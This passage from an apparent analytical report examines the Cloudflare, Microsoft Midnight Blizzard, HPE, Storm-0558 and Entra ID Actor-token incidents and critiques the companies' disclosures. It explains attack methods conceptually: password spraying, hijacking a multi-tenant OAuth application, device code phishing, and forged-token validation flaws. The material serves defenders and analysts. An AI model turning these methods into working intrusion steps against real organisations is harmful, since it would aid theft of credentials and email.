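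Over the next day, the intruder looked through the repositories where Cloudflare stores its source code and copied 76 of them to the Atlassian server as archives. Cloudflare could not tell whether the archives had left the server, so it assumed they had.

At 15:58 on Thanksgiving Day, the intruder added the Smartsheet account to an administrator group, which triggered an automatic alert two minutes later. The security team's response ran into the next day:

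| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| November 23, 16:00 | The security team receives the alert |
| 16:12 | Analysts start investigating |
| 16:35 | They disable the Smartsheet account |
| 17:23 | They find and disable the fake employee's account |
| 21:31 | They block the intruder's known IP addresses |
| November 24, 10:44 | Last known activity by the intruder |
| 11:59 | Staff remove the remote-control software |

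Cloudflare took 35 minutes to disable the first account, which was quick, especially on a national holiday. But the remote-control software stayed on the server for almost 20 hours after the alert, and the intruder's last known activity came 13 hours after Cloudflare blocked the known addresses. That activity may have been only the software trying to contact its operator, but Prince and colleagues did not describe it.

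They also listed no alert for the creation of the fake employee on November 16 or the installation of the software on November 22. Cloudflare caught the intruder because of a change to a group. The intruder may not have needed to make that change, since the Smartsheet account was already an administrator in Jira.

Ranee Bray, chief of staff of Cloudflare's security team, later said in another company broadcast that she was sure the attackers had chosen Thanksgiving deliberately (Tomé, Bray and colleagues, 2024, *Teamwork for Internet security*). The installation on the eve of the holiday fits her theory. But the intruder had already been reading tickets and wiki pages the week before, and Thanksgiving was the day Cloudflare noticed the intrusion.

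### What the intruder looked for

Cloudflare's logs allowed it to count what the intruder had opened:

| Material | Total at Cloudflare | Opened by the intruder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jira tickets | 2,059,357 | 36 | 0.002% |
| Wiki pages | 194,100 | 202 | 0.1% |
| Code repositories | 11,904 | 120, of which 76 archived | 1% |

These small shares are less reassuring than they look, because the intruder chose what to read. The intruder searched the wiki for terms including "remote access", "secret" and "token". The tickets they read covered software vulnerabilities, replacing secrets, bypassing MFA, network access and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. If the Okta tickets were detailed enough, the intruder could have learned what Cloudflare had noticed in October and how it had responded.

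Almost all of the 76 archived repositories concerned how Cloudflare handles backups, remote access and identity, how it configures and manages its global network, and how it uses two common tools for running many servers. A few contained encrypted passwords or keys, which Cloudflare replaced immediately even though the encryption was strong.

Prince and colleagues concluded that the intruder wanted "persistent and widespread access" to Cloudflare's global network. What the intruder chose to read supports this conclusion, as does the attempt to reach equipment in São Paulo that was due to join the network. The intruder did not go after customers' data or settings, which an extortion group would probably have wanted. Cloudflare had equipment in more than 320 cities by March 2024, and it warned investors in the quarterly report that malicious code on machines in any one of them could affect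 all its products worldwide.

Cloudflare blamed a nation state but did not name one. It said colleagues in industry and government had helped it reach this view, but it did not publish their evidence. Elsewhere in the same post, and in the quarterly report, the company called the intruder only a "likely" nation state.

The technical details Cloudflare released do not point to any country. The two IP addresses it listed for the intruder belonged to hosting companies in Bucharest and London, and the remote-control software is widely used, including by security testers. The intruder read selectively and showed an interest in infrastructure, which is consistent with espionage, but many governments would want access to a network like Cloudflare's.

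It is also uncertain whether the same people carried out the October and November attacks. Cloudflare wrote as if they had. Nearly four weeks passed between the attack on October 18 and the first probing on November 14. An intruder who already held the credentials had no need to hurry, but the delay also gave the original thief time to pass them to someone else. Okta's investigation named no suspect.

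### The clean-up

By Sunday, November 26, Cloudflare's chief security officer had a plan to secure the company in case the attacker returned. The next day, the company moved a large part of its technical staff onto a project it called "Code Red". Bray said other departments, including finance, communications and human resources, also had to put the project's requests ahead of their own work. CrowdStrike reported its findings to the project daily so managers could change priorities if it discovered something new. Bray described a 30-day effort, but according to the dates Prince and colleagues gave, the immediate work lasted 39 days, until January 5. Less urgent improvements continued after that.

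This time Cloudflare replaced all of its more than 5,000 production credentials, so that none would be missed because someone wrongly believed it was unused. Its staff examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder and physically separated test systems from the rest. They also reinstalled the software on every machine in the global network, though they had found no evidence that the intruder had reached any of them.

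Cloudflare sent the São Paulo equipment back to its manufacturers. Their investigators found nothing wrong with it, but Cloudflare replaced it anyway. Staff also searched old tickets and source code for forgotten passwords, and deleted all the HAR files that employees had uploaded to the wiki, in case any contained tokens.

Cloudflare was less concerned about losing the source code itself, because it sells a service rather than software that customers install, and it has already published much of its code. Its engineers concentrated on checking the 76 repositories for embedded secrets and exploitable vulnerabilities. This was a sensible priority, but an intruder with copies of those repositories could still learn from them long after Code Red ended, because a company can't change how it manages identity and remote access across a global network as quickly as it can replace a stolen password.

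Cloudflare told investors that the intrusion had increased its costs, without saying by how much, but had not materially affected its business. In its annual report, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Cloudflare, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2024), the company said that past incidents in general had not had a material effect either, and acknowledged that its defences had not always detected or prevented unauthorized activity. Materiality is a standard for investors, and a security failure can be serious without meeting it.

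Cloudflare publicly disclosed the intrusion ten weeks after discovering it. In October, it had urged Okta to tell affected customers promptly. Cloudflare could reasonably answer that its own intrusion affected no customers. But it published the intruder's IP addresses so that other victims of the Okta breach could search their logs, and those companies could have used the addresses in November.

### How well the internal barriers held

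Prince and two other executives wrote that access controls, firewall rules and hardware keys had limited the intruder's movement. Cloudflare enforces these with its own "Zero Trust" products, which require users and devices to prove they are authorized to open each application, even from inside the company's network. The executives compared the design to a ship's bulkheads, which keep a leak in one compartment from flooding the rest.

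The logs showed that the intruder tried and failed to reach Cloudflare's internal metrics, network configuration, alerting systems, and software build and release systems. The build and release systems were especially important because an intruder who controlled them might have been able to insert code into Cloudflare's products. Cloudflare found no sign that the intruder had reached its data centres, customer databases, AI models or the keys that protect encrypted web traffic. CrowdStrike found no activity that Cloudflare had missed, and it agreed that the last sign of the intruder was at 10:44 on November 24.

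This evidence, however, comes from Cloudflare and from CrowdStrike, which Cloudflare hired and whose conclusions it summarized in its own post. Cloudflare also sells the products that it credited with stopping the attack. Investigators who rely on logs can overlook entries, as Okta's did in October, and Prince and colleagues gave that possibility as one reason for the huge clean-up. Reinstalling every machine in the network was an expensive precaution in case the attack had not been contained, so the company's caution is more convincing than its claims about its products.

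Some details complicate the view that Cloudflare's internal barriers held. Its gateway accepted the Moveworks token because the token was still valid, so the first barrier did not stop the intruder. The intruder could try to reach the console server in São Paulo because Cloudflare had not enforced one of its access rules. Something else blocked the connection, but Prince and colleagues did not identify it. They wrote that the intruder's access was limited to the Atlassian software and its server, although their own timeline shows that the intruder also entered the AWS environment, which they described as containing nothing important.

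The barriers between the Atlassian server and the global network probably held, since two investigations and an inspection of the São Paulo hardware found no evidence that the intruder got past them. But they did not have to hold for long, because the alert came about 26 hours after the intruder installed the remote-control software, and Cloudflare had shut off all access by the following day. It is much less certain that they would have stopped an intruder who had months to study the stolen repositories and keep trying.

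## Midnight Blizzard's entry into Microsoft's corporate email

In late November 2023, Russian spies guessed the password of an account in an old Microsoft test tenant. From there they reached the email of Microsoft's senior leaders and of staff in its cybersecurity and legal departments. They read the mail through applications they had created, so they did not need any executive's password or second factor. Microsoft noticed on January 12, 2024, about six weeks after the intrusion began.

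Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group that other security companies call APT29 or Cozy Bear. The US and British governments identify it as the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft traces the group's spying to early 2018 and says its main targets are governments, diplomats, non-governmental organizations and IT companies, mostly in the United States and Europe. As of June 2024, the Russian government had not responded to Microsoft's allegations, according to Rappler.

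### A password guessed slowly

Many login systems lock an account after several wrong passwords in a row, which stops an attacker from trying thousands of passwords on one account. In password spraying, the attacker instead tries one likely password on many accounts, waits, and then tries another. Three guesses at each of 1,000 accounts give the attacker 3,000 chances to find a weak password, with too few failures on any one account to lock it.

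Midnight Blizzard made its password guessing harder to notice by targeting a limited number of accounts and making few attempts on each. It also sent its traffic through residential proxies, which relay connections through ordinary users' internet addresses, so the guesses did not come from one suspicious place. Microsoft warned that searching logs for known IP addresses, which had exposed Okta's intruder, was not enough against Midnight Blizzard because the addresses changed too quickly.

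The test account did not have MFA, so the password alone was enough to log in. The Stack noted that Microsoft has not said what the password was or how many guesses it took. Microsoft described the tenant as a "legacy, non-production" one and said its current policies would require the same team to turn on MFA if they set the tenant up today.

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, called Microsoft's use of the word "legacy" a dodge because the tenant still had a way into the company's production systems in January 2024. Stamos worked for SentinelOne, a Microsoft competitor, but he was right about this. The tenant's age may explain why it lacked MFA, but not why anything in a test tenant could reach senior executives' email.

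### How a test tenant could reach the corporate one

An account in one tenant normally gives no access to another, so the guessed password should have exposed only some test data. But an old OAuth application connected the two tenants, and it had what Microsoft called "elevated access to the Microsoft corporate environment".

Microsoft did not explain the connection further. The most careful public reconstruction is in *Microsoft Breach* (Robbins, 2024). Andy Robbins, a researcher at the security company SpecterOps, co-created BloodHound, a tool that finds chains of permissions an attacker could follow.

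His explanation depends on how Entra ID handles an application that works in more than one tenant. The tenant where a developer creates the application holds its *app registration*, which includes the secrets or certificates that the application uses to log in. When another tenant admits the application, Entra ID creates a *service principal* there, a local identity for the application, and that tenant's administrators decide what it may do. A login then works like this:

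1. The application asks Entra ID for a token for the second tenant and presents its secret.
2. Entra ID checks the secret against the registration in the first tenant.
3. It issues a token with the permissions that the second tenant has granted.

No person takes part, so there is no MFA prompt. This arrangement is normal and useful because it lets a software company register a product once and offer it to thousands of customers. Robbins points out that Okta has an application that legitimately uses very powerful permissions in its customers' Microsoft tenants. But anyone who can add a secret to the registration in the first tenant can use the application's permissions in the second.

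Robbins concluded that the old application was registered in Microsoft's test tenant and had a service principal in the corporate tenant, where an administrator had at some point granted it powerful permissions. The intruders' account in the test tenant could probably add a new secret to the registration, which would let them log in to the corporate tenant as the application. Someone at Microsoft had already approved the application's access to the corporate tenant, so the intruders got in without breaking the boundary between the tenants.

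The cloud security company Wiz gives the same explanation in *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment*. Microsoft has not published a diagram or list of settings that would confirm it, but it is hard to see what else "elevated access" could mean for an application that intruders took over from a test tenant.

According to Microsoft, once the intruders were in the corporate tenant, they created more OAuth applications and a new user account to approve them. They then used the old application to give the new ones the `full_access_as_app` role, which lets a program open mailboxes without their owners logging in. The new applications read the mail through Exchange Web Services, Microsoft's interface for programs that work with its email system.

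If the old application was as powerful as Robbins believes, it could have read the mail itself. He suggested to The Stack that the intruders wanted a second way in and to avoid drawing attention to the old application while they copied email.

### Which permissions the old application had

Microsoft did not name the old application or list its permissions. Robbins and Wiz tried to work out the permissions from what the intruders had done with the application, and reached different conclusions.

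Robbins started from the most demanding step, giving the mailbox role to the new applications. An application can do this only if it has one of three top administrator roles or one of two permissions in Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to read and change a Microsoft tenant. He thought the most likely of these was `AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All`, which lets an application give any Graph permission to itself or another application without an administrator's consent. An application with only this permission could have given itself everything else it needed, including the right to create a user.

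Wiz thought the application might have had four permissions, each allowing one of the intruders' actions: creating a user, making that user an administrator, creating applications and giving those applications roles. Robbins considered the last permission sufficient on its own.

Wiz and Robbins disagree mainly about whether the new user had to be an administrator. Wiz reasoned that the mailbox role requires an administrator's consent, so the new user must have been one. Robbins thought an ordinary user would have been enough. By default, ordinary users can approve an application that asks for modest permissions, and their approval creates the application's service principal in the tenant. The old application could then have added the mailbox role without anyone's consent.

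| Question | Microsoft | Robbins | Wiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did the intruders take over the old application? | "Compromised" it | Probably added a new secret | Added a new secret |
| What could it do in the corporate tenant? | "Elevated access" | Most likely one permission, which allowed all the rest | Possibly four permissions |
| Was the new user an administrator? | Not stated | Not necessarily | Yes |
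| Where did the intruders create the new applications? | Not stated | Unknown, and makes no difference | Assumed to be the test tenant |

Microsoft's wording favours Robbins's version, because Microsoft says the intruders used the old application, not the new user, to grant the mailbox role. His version is also simpler, since if the application had the permission that appears on both lists, nobody needed to have granted it the other three in advance. Wiz was open about its assumptions and said that Microsoft's account was missing significant pieces.

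On either reading, the intruders could have made themselves the equivalent of a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in a tenant. Robbins wrote that they had "complete, unmitigated control of the Microsoft corporate tenant". Microsoft reported only that they had entered a very small percentage of its mailboxes. These accounts can both be true, because Robbins was describing what the intruders had the power to do and Microsoft was describing what it had found them doing. Neither Robbins nor Wiz saw the tenant, so their conclusions depend on Microsoft having described the grant precisely. If it did, Robbins's conclusion is strong, because the rules on who can grant that role are strict.

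An application like this is easy to overlook. Robbins showed that Microsoft's administration website listed the applications with Graph permissions, but not which permissions each one had or which tenant it came from. To find these, he had to open his browser's developer tools, copy the raw data behind the page and search it for long identification codes. Permission names can also be misleading. He gave the example of `Directory.ReadWrite.All`, which sounds much more powerful than it is.

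This is a reasonable excuse for a small customer, but a weaker one for Microsoft, which designed the website. Microsoft also knew how the group worked. It wrote that Midnight Blizzard had previously abused OAuth applications to access other organizations' email.

### What Microsoft knew, and when

Microsoft's investigators found the intrusion by reviewing Exchange Web Services activity in audit logs, helped by what they already knew about the group. Microsoft had removed the intruders' access to the mailboxes by about January 13, a day after detecting the intrusion, according to the regulatory filing in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-19 MICROSOFT CORP Cybersecurity Incident* (2024).

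Microsoft disclosed the intrusion on Friday, January 19, in a blog post and a filing late that afternoon. It said the intruders had copied some emails and attachments, and had at first been looking for information about Midnight Blizzard itself. In the post, Microsoft said the intruders had used the test account's permissions to reach the mailboxes, but it did not mention OAuth applications.

Microsoft then published its technical account on January 25. It also disclosed that the group had been targeting other organizations, and it recommended several of Microsoft's own security products, some of which cost extra. Stamos compared this on LinkedIn to charging for seat belts, The Stack reported. One recommended detection rule looks for applications that receive `full_access_as_app`. Microsoft did not say whether it was running that rule on its own tenant in November.

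In the January 19 post, Microsoft (2024) said there was so far no evidence that the intruders had "any access to customer environments, production systems, source code, or AI systems". On March 8, Microsoft (2024) reported that the intruders had used information from the stolen emails to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems. The March update did not mention AI systems. Microsoft did not say which code the intruders had seen or when.

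The emails contained secrets (passwords and other credentials). Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* cites an Associated Press report that these included certificates and authentication keys. As at Cloudflare, shutting the intruders out did not invalidate the secrets they had already copied. Microsoft had to search the stolen mail for secrets and cancel each one, or tell the customer who owned it, before the intruders tried to use it.

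Microsoft's amended filing in March said that Midnight Blizzard "continues to use" the stolen information and that further unauthorized access might occur. Some parts of the attack had also grown, including password spraying, which increased as much as tenfold in February from an already large volume in January. Microsoft reported no material effect on its operations.

The January statement may have honestly reported what the company had found in its first week. But "no evidence to date" is a weak assurance when the investigators have not finished reading the stolen mail, and readers could easily have taken it to mean that the source code was safe.

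### Not a breach of the login service

Nobody has reported that the intruders broke the service that logs in Microsoft's customers, though the common and accurate press description, "a hack of Microsoft," can suggest that they did. They entered two tenants that belonged to Microsoft through a weak password and an application with excessive permissions, mistakes that any Entra ID customer could have made. They read mail with tokens that Entra ID had issued in the normal way, unlike the forged tokens used in the Storm-0558 intrusion earlier in 2023.

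In March 2024, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the intruders had compromised any customer-facing systems it hosted, and it repeated this to The Record in August. The evidence comes from Microsoft itself, but it is consistent with what the intruders did next. They searched old emails for passwords and tried to guess more, which a group able to forge logins for any customer would have had little reason to do.

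Microsoft's position as a provider still made the breach worse for other organizations, because some customers had included credentials in emails to Microsoft about their systems, much as Okta's customers had in their HAR files.

### The customers in the stolen mail

The effects reached US government agencies first. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent Emergency Directive 24-02 to agencies on April 2, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA issues Emergency Directive 24-02 in response to Russian cyber threat*. Such directives bind the government's civilian agencies but not the Defense Department or the intelligence services. CISA (2024) made the directive public on April 11 and said the theft might have affected other organizations too.

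CISA's directive *ED 24-02* called the stolen correspondence "a grave and unacceptable risk to agencies". Any agency that learned of an exposed password, token or key had to deal with it immediately. By April 30, it also had to reset credentials in the affected applications, shut down any of those applications it no longer needed, and check its logs for signs that the stolen credentials had been used. Every agency whose mail the intruders had taken had until the same date to identify the full content of that correspondence and analyse the possible damage, even if Microsoft had not found any secrets in it.

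The agencies needed Microsoft's help to do this because the intruders had copied the emails from Microsoft's mailboxes, not the agencies' own. Microsoft promised to send metadata, such as the sender and date, for every email that contained a secret. It would supply metadata for the other emails if a joint federal investigative task force asked.

CISA closed the directive in January 2026, along with nine older ones. The agency had determined that the directive had met its objectives, according to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*.

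Gorrivan, Tarabay and Gorelick reported in *Government says Veterans Affairs and State Departments were swept up* (2024) that the intruders used a credential from the stolen mail to enter a test environment in the Department of Veterans Affairs' Microsoft cloud account. The intrusion lasted one second. Officials thought the group was checking whether the credential worked, presumably so that it could return later. The department found no sign that the intruders had obtained other credentials, but it changed login details across all its Microsoft environments.

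Officials dated that intrusion to around January, and Microsoft notified the department in March. The intruders were therefore testing a customer's credential at about the time Microsoft was reporting no evidence of access to customer environments. Microsoft's March statement was narrower and referred only to "Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems". Someone who logs in to a customer's account with the customer's own credential has not necessarily compromised such a system.

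The Peace Corps and the US Agency for Global Media, which runs government-funded news services abroad, also confirmed that Microsoft had notified them. Bloomberg had reported that the breach exposed more than a dozen state agencies and public universities in Texas. In late June, more than five months after its first announcement, Microsoft was still telling customers which of their emails the group had taken, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Tells Some Clients That Russian Hackers Viewed Emails* (2024).

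Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, reported a data breach to the country's privacy regulator on May 2. The Record revealed this in August in *Russian spies hacked UK government data and emails earlier this year*, using a freedom of information request. The government stressed that the spies had not entered the Home Office's own systems and that Microsoft had been holding the stolen data. British organizations must report a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, so the Home Office probably learned that its data was involved long after January. The regulator took no further action.

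### Hewlett Packard Enterprise

On January 24, 2024, five days after Microsoft's announcement, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) disclosed that Midnight Blizzard had stolen email from it too. The email was in Microsoft's Office 365 service, according to CRN's *HPE Hit By Midnight Blizzard Attack*.

Midnight Blizzard broke into HPE before it broke into Microsoft, so it did not find its way to HPE through Microsoft's mail. According to the filing in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-24 Hewlett Packard Enterprise Co Cybersecurity Incident* (2024), the group started copying HPE's data in May 2023, six months before it guessed the password of Microsoft's test account. It took mail from a small percentage of HPE's mailboxes, including those of cybersecurity staff, and it also targeted cybersecurity staff at Microsoft.

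According to HPE's filing, the company had already been notified in June 2023 that the same group had taken a limited number of files from SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. HPE investigated with outside experts and took steps intended to end the intrusion. On December 12, about seven months after the email theft began, it was notified that the group had been in its email as well. HPE concluded that the two thefts were probably related. A company spokesperson declined to tell Cybersecurity Dive who had given the December notice.

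HPE did not explain in the filing how the group had entered its email. Stamos asserted that the group had used the same weaknesses in Entra ID and Microsoft 365 against other companies. This is plausible for HPE because the cases are similar, but it is not established.

On January 29, 2025, more than 13 months after learning of the theft, HPE began writing to people whose personal information was in the stolen data, according to *Notice of Data Event* (Thomson, 2025), a letter from HPE's lawyer to Maryland's attorney general. HPE first had to review the data to find out whose details it contained. By then it had also replaced passwords, tokens and keys, and tightened the login rules for privileged accounts.

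### Asking users to log the spies in

Password spraying works only on accounts with weak passwords and no MFA. From August 2024, a group that Microsoft provisionally named Storm-2372 used device code phishing, which works even when the victim has a strong password and MFA. In *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025), Microsoft linked the group to Russian interests with moderate confidence. On July 31, 2026, it added that Storm-2372 was a Midnight Blizzard subgroup that specializes in getting into accounts.

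The method exploits a login process for devices such as televisions, where typing a password is awkward. The device displays a short code, and the user enters it on a phone or laptop and logs in there. The service then sends the tokens to the device.

The spy group Storm-2372 requested a login code for its own device and sent it to the target as the meeting ID in a fake Microsoft Teams invitation. When the target entered the code on Microsoft's real login page and logged in, Entra ID sent the resulting tokens to the group. Because the site was genuine, a hardware key would have worked normally and helped the attack succeed.

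The spies often began by posing as a prominent person on WhatsApp, Signal or Teams. Once in a mailbox, they searched it for words such as "password", "secret" and "credentials". Attackers had already found such material very useful in Microsoft's own email. The spies also used the victim's address to send new invitations to colleagues.

In February 2025, within a day of Microsoft's report, the group switched to requesting tokens that let it register its own device in the victim's tenant. From that device it could obtain a Primary Refresh Token, which a registered device uses to get tokens for many applications. Microsoft advised organizations to block device-code logins wherever they didn't need them and to restrict who can register devices.

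According to Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), a second branch of Midnight Blizzard, Storm-2945, has used similar methods against Microsoft 365 accounts since February 2026, with AI supporting a significant part of its operations. In May it began tampering with the Wi-Fi networks of hotels and other venues. Guests who connected might see a fake browser or system update containing malware, which could steal saved passwords, session cookies and Microsoft 365 single sign-on tokens. From July 16, some guests instead saw a request to enter a device code on Microsoft's real login page. Travellers who expect a login page on hotel Wi-Fi have less reason than usual to be suspicious.

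Storm-2945 was now using hotel Wi-Fi to reach corporate accounts, a route 1Password had briefly suspected in 2023. Microsoft had not established how the group got into the networks, but many of them used similar equipment and management systems. Microsoft thought the group might have access to services that many venues share, rather than breaking into each one separately.

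## Flaws in Microsoft's own token system: Storm-0558 and the 2025 Entra ID vulnerability

Midnight Blizzard read Microsoft's email with genuine tokens. In two other cases, the flaw was in how Microsoft signed or checked tokens, which put far more tenants at risk. In May and June 2023, Chinese spies used a stolen signing key to read the email of senior US officials. In July 2025, a researcher found that an old Microsoft interface would have let him act as an administrator in almost any organization's Entra ID tenant.

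The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest account of the intrusion. The board, a US government panel that had earlier examined Lapsus$, gathered evidence from 20 organizations. Microsoft cooperated fully, but it was the only possible source for much of the technical evidence.

### A consumer key that opened business email

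Microsoft has separate login systems for consumers and organizations. The consumer system, designed more than 20 years ago, handles personal accounts such as those at Outlook.com, while Entra ID handles business accounts. Each system signs tokens with its own keys, so a consumer key should not give access to business email.

The spies, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had a consumer signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. It should have stopped working long before they used it. Providers regularly replace, or "rotate", their signing keys so that a stolen one eventually stops working. Microsoft had automated this for Entra ID, but its staff still rotated consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. They stopped altogether in 2021, after a major outage linked to the manual process. Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March of that year, but it delayed the removal and had no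 system to alert staff to ageing keys.

An old consumer key should still have opened only consumer accounts. The reason it opened business email goes back to September 2018, when Microsoft began publishing the public keys for its consumer and business systems in one place to help developers whose applications served both kinds of user. Applications using the shared list had to check both that a signature was genuine and that the key belonged to the right system. Microsoft explained this in its documentation, but the code library it gave developers checked only the signature.

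Microsoft's email developers moved to the shared list of signing keys in 2022 and wrongly assumed that the library fully validated tokens, according to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). The email system therefore accepted a forged token because its signature was valid, without checking whether the key was allowed to sign tokens for business users.

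Storm-0558 needed both errors to read business email. If Microsoft had retired the key on time, the forged tokens would have failed everywhere. If the email system had checked which system the key belonged to, the spies could have opened personal accounts but not the State Department's. The key also seems to have become more useful after the theft, since Microsoft suspects the group stole it in 2021, a year before business email began to accept consumer keys. Microsoft does not know when the group noticed the change, but thinks the group may have discovered it by trial and error.

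With the key and the flaw together, the group could open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The Board found that the key could also have opened other applications, including some made by other companies, if they accepted consumer accounts or had made the same checking mistake. Based on its logs, Microsoft was confident that the group had used the key only for email.

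### The alert at the State Department

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. On June 15, 2023, the department's security team noticed unusual access to its email. The team had learned which applications normally opened the department's mailboxes and had written rules to flag anything else. One of these rules, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts on June 16. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

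The rule relied on a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to messages in a mailbox. CISA later imitated the attack and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the log. But Microsoft supplied it only to customers with a premium licence, which the State Department had and few if any of the other victims did.

Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen a password or compromised a device. On June 26 it realized that they were using tokens its identity system had never issued. The Board's dates are hard to reconcile, because it also wrote that Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24, before this discovery. Once Microsoft invalidated the key, the group almost immediately began phishing the same mailboxes, which is good evidence that its forged tokens had stopped working. Because Microsoft's systems no longer signed anything with the key,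 investigators knew that any new token carrying its signature came from the intruders.

Victims without the premium log had to depend on Microsoft. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on June 23 that intruders had taken its data on June 21. Logs that Microsoft supplied later showed that the first access was on June 6. Microsoft turned on the better logging for Commerce but had not kept the earlier records, so the department could not check for itself. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices because Microsoft initially suspected that the intruders had copied tokens from them, a suspicion that was not borne out.

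The Board recommended that cloud companies provide this kind of log to everyone at no extra charge. Wider access would have helped the investigations but might not have produced many more alerts, because few organizations that had the log studied it closely, and the State Department's rules drew on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access.

### Whose email the group read

Storm-0558 got into the email of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The count of 22 is the Cyber Safety Review Board's and comes from a later Microsoft briefing, while some press reports, including Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*, give 25. The victims included the State and Commerce departments, the House of Representatives, three think tanks, four foreign government bodies and four educational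 institutions.

The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. No public total covers all the victims, and British investigators could not determine how many messages their organizations had lost. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Microsoft dated the start to May 15, but it normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun earlier.

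The choice of mailboxes leaves little doubt that the purpose was espionage. Storm-0558 read the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and State Department staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing. Microsoft believes that the group kept its list of targets short to avoid detection, so the number of victims is a poor measure of how many mailboxes the key could open.

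Microsoft also had difficulty notifying victims. It sent warnings by email, text message and pop-up, and some recipients took them for spam. Don Bacon, a congressman on the House Armed Services Committee, thought the email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent. He changed it without using the link, though a new password could not have kept the spies out. He learned what had happened when the FBI contacted him a month later.

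### How the key left Microsoft

Nobody outside Storm-0558 is known to have learned how the group obtained Microsoft's signing key. On September 6, 2023, Microsoft published a possible explanation. It said that its consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump, for engineers to study, and that a software fault had left the key in the snapshot. Staff had then moved the file from the isolated signing network to the corporate network, where Storm-0558 had taken over an engineer's account that could open it. Microsoft acknowledged that it had no logs of the theft, but called this the "most probable mechanism".

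Soon after publishing this, Microsoft realized that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board in November but did not tell the public until March 12, 2024, when it added a correction to the original post. By then the Board had repeatedly asked about Microsoft's plans to correct the post. Microsoft had earlier told the Board that the errors were "not material", and declined to explain its deliberations because they involved legal advice.

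The Board was right to reject the "not material" argument. A customer who believes Microsoft has found and closed the hole will judge the risk differently from one who knows the company has not found it. The six-month delay is also harder to excuse than Okta's revisions in 2023, because Okta at least published its corrections within days or weeks of discovering its mistakes.

In the correction, Microsoft kept a more general version of the theory as its leading hypothesis: someone had mistakenly moved key material out of the signing environment, and the group had reached it through the engineer's account. Microsoft had examined 46 hypotheses in all, including a dishonest employee and a quantum computer able to break the encryption, and was still investigating when the Board finished its review in March 2024.

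Storm-0558 did take over the engineer's account. In April 2020, Microsoft completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, a maker of 5G technology. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the device of one of Affirmed's engineers. After Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login, the group copied a token from the device and used it to enter Microsoft's network as that employee. The group was in the network between April and August 2021 and looked for documents about identity systems.

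Microsoft connects this intrusion with the key mainly because it knows of no other intrusion by the same group. That makes it a reasonable lead, but it is not evidence that the group stole the key this way. The Board also considered it unresolved whether the group had taken other keys. Microsoft replaced its other signing keys in the summer of 2023, which should have made any old copies useless but would not stop someone from stealing the new keys by the same unknown route.

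### The Board's verdict and Microsoft's response

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It said Microsoft could have stopped or narrowed the attack by continuing to rotate its consumer keys, setting an alert for old ones, checking which system a key belonged to, or looking for tokens that did not match the way its own systems made them. Other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked, and the Board thought these could have blocked or exposed the attack.

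These arguments are not equally strong. Retiring the 2016 key would have stopped the actual attack, but the group might have stolen a newer key instead, since nobody knows how it stole that one. Checking which system the key belonged to would have protected every business mailbox, no matter how or when the key was stolen, but not the 503 personal accounts, where a consumer key is supposed to work. Only detecting the forged tokens, or using a key the group could not steal, would have protected everyone.

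Google told the Board that it had linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, which broke into Google and many other companies in 2009. It said it had also linked the entity to the 2011 theft from the security company RSA of the secrets behind its login codes. Google competes with Microsoft and had an interest in emphasizing that it had learned from its own breach. But if the links are correct, these attackers had pursued login systems for over a decade, and Microsoft had ample reason to expect them.

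Microsoft fixed the specific faults: it updated the library to check which system a key belonged to, banned staff from taking crash dumps out of the signing environment, and added monitoring for suspicious activity in its identity systems. Its broader response was the Secure Future Initiative, a security overhaul that began in late 2023. Robert Joyce, a member of the panel, was fairly positive about the initiative, writing days after the report's release that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to remove ageing technology and strengthen its basic security (Joyce, 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board*).

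### An old interface that ignored the tenant

The next serious fault to become public also involved ageing technology. In July 2025, Dirk-jan Mollema, the Dutch founder of Outsider Security, was preparing two conference talks when he found what he called the most impactful Entra ID vulnerability he would probably ever find. In *One Token to rule them all*, he traced it to undocumented internal tokens and an interface that did not check them properly.

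Microsoft's services sometimes need to act for a user in another service, as when the email system requests something from the document system. They could use "Actor tokens" to identify that user. An Actor token was valid for 24 hours, and nobody could revoke it sooner. It also bypassed Conditional Access, the rules an organization can set to require a second factor or a company laptop. Mollema thought Microsoft should never have created such a design, even for use inside a single tenant.

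Azure AD Graph, an old interface for reading and changing a tenant's settings, accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. Mollema could therefore take a token from his own test tenant and use it to act as a user in a different one. Anyone can set up a tenant, so an attacker would have needed no stolen key, password or existing access, only a few facts about the target that Mollema considered easy to obtain.

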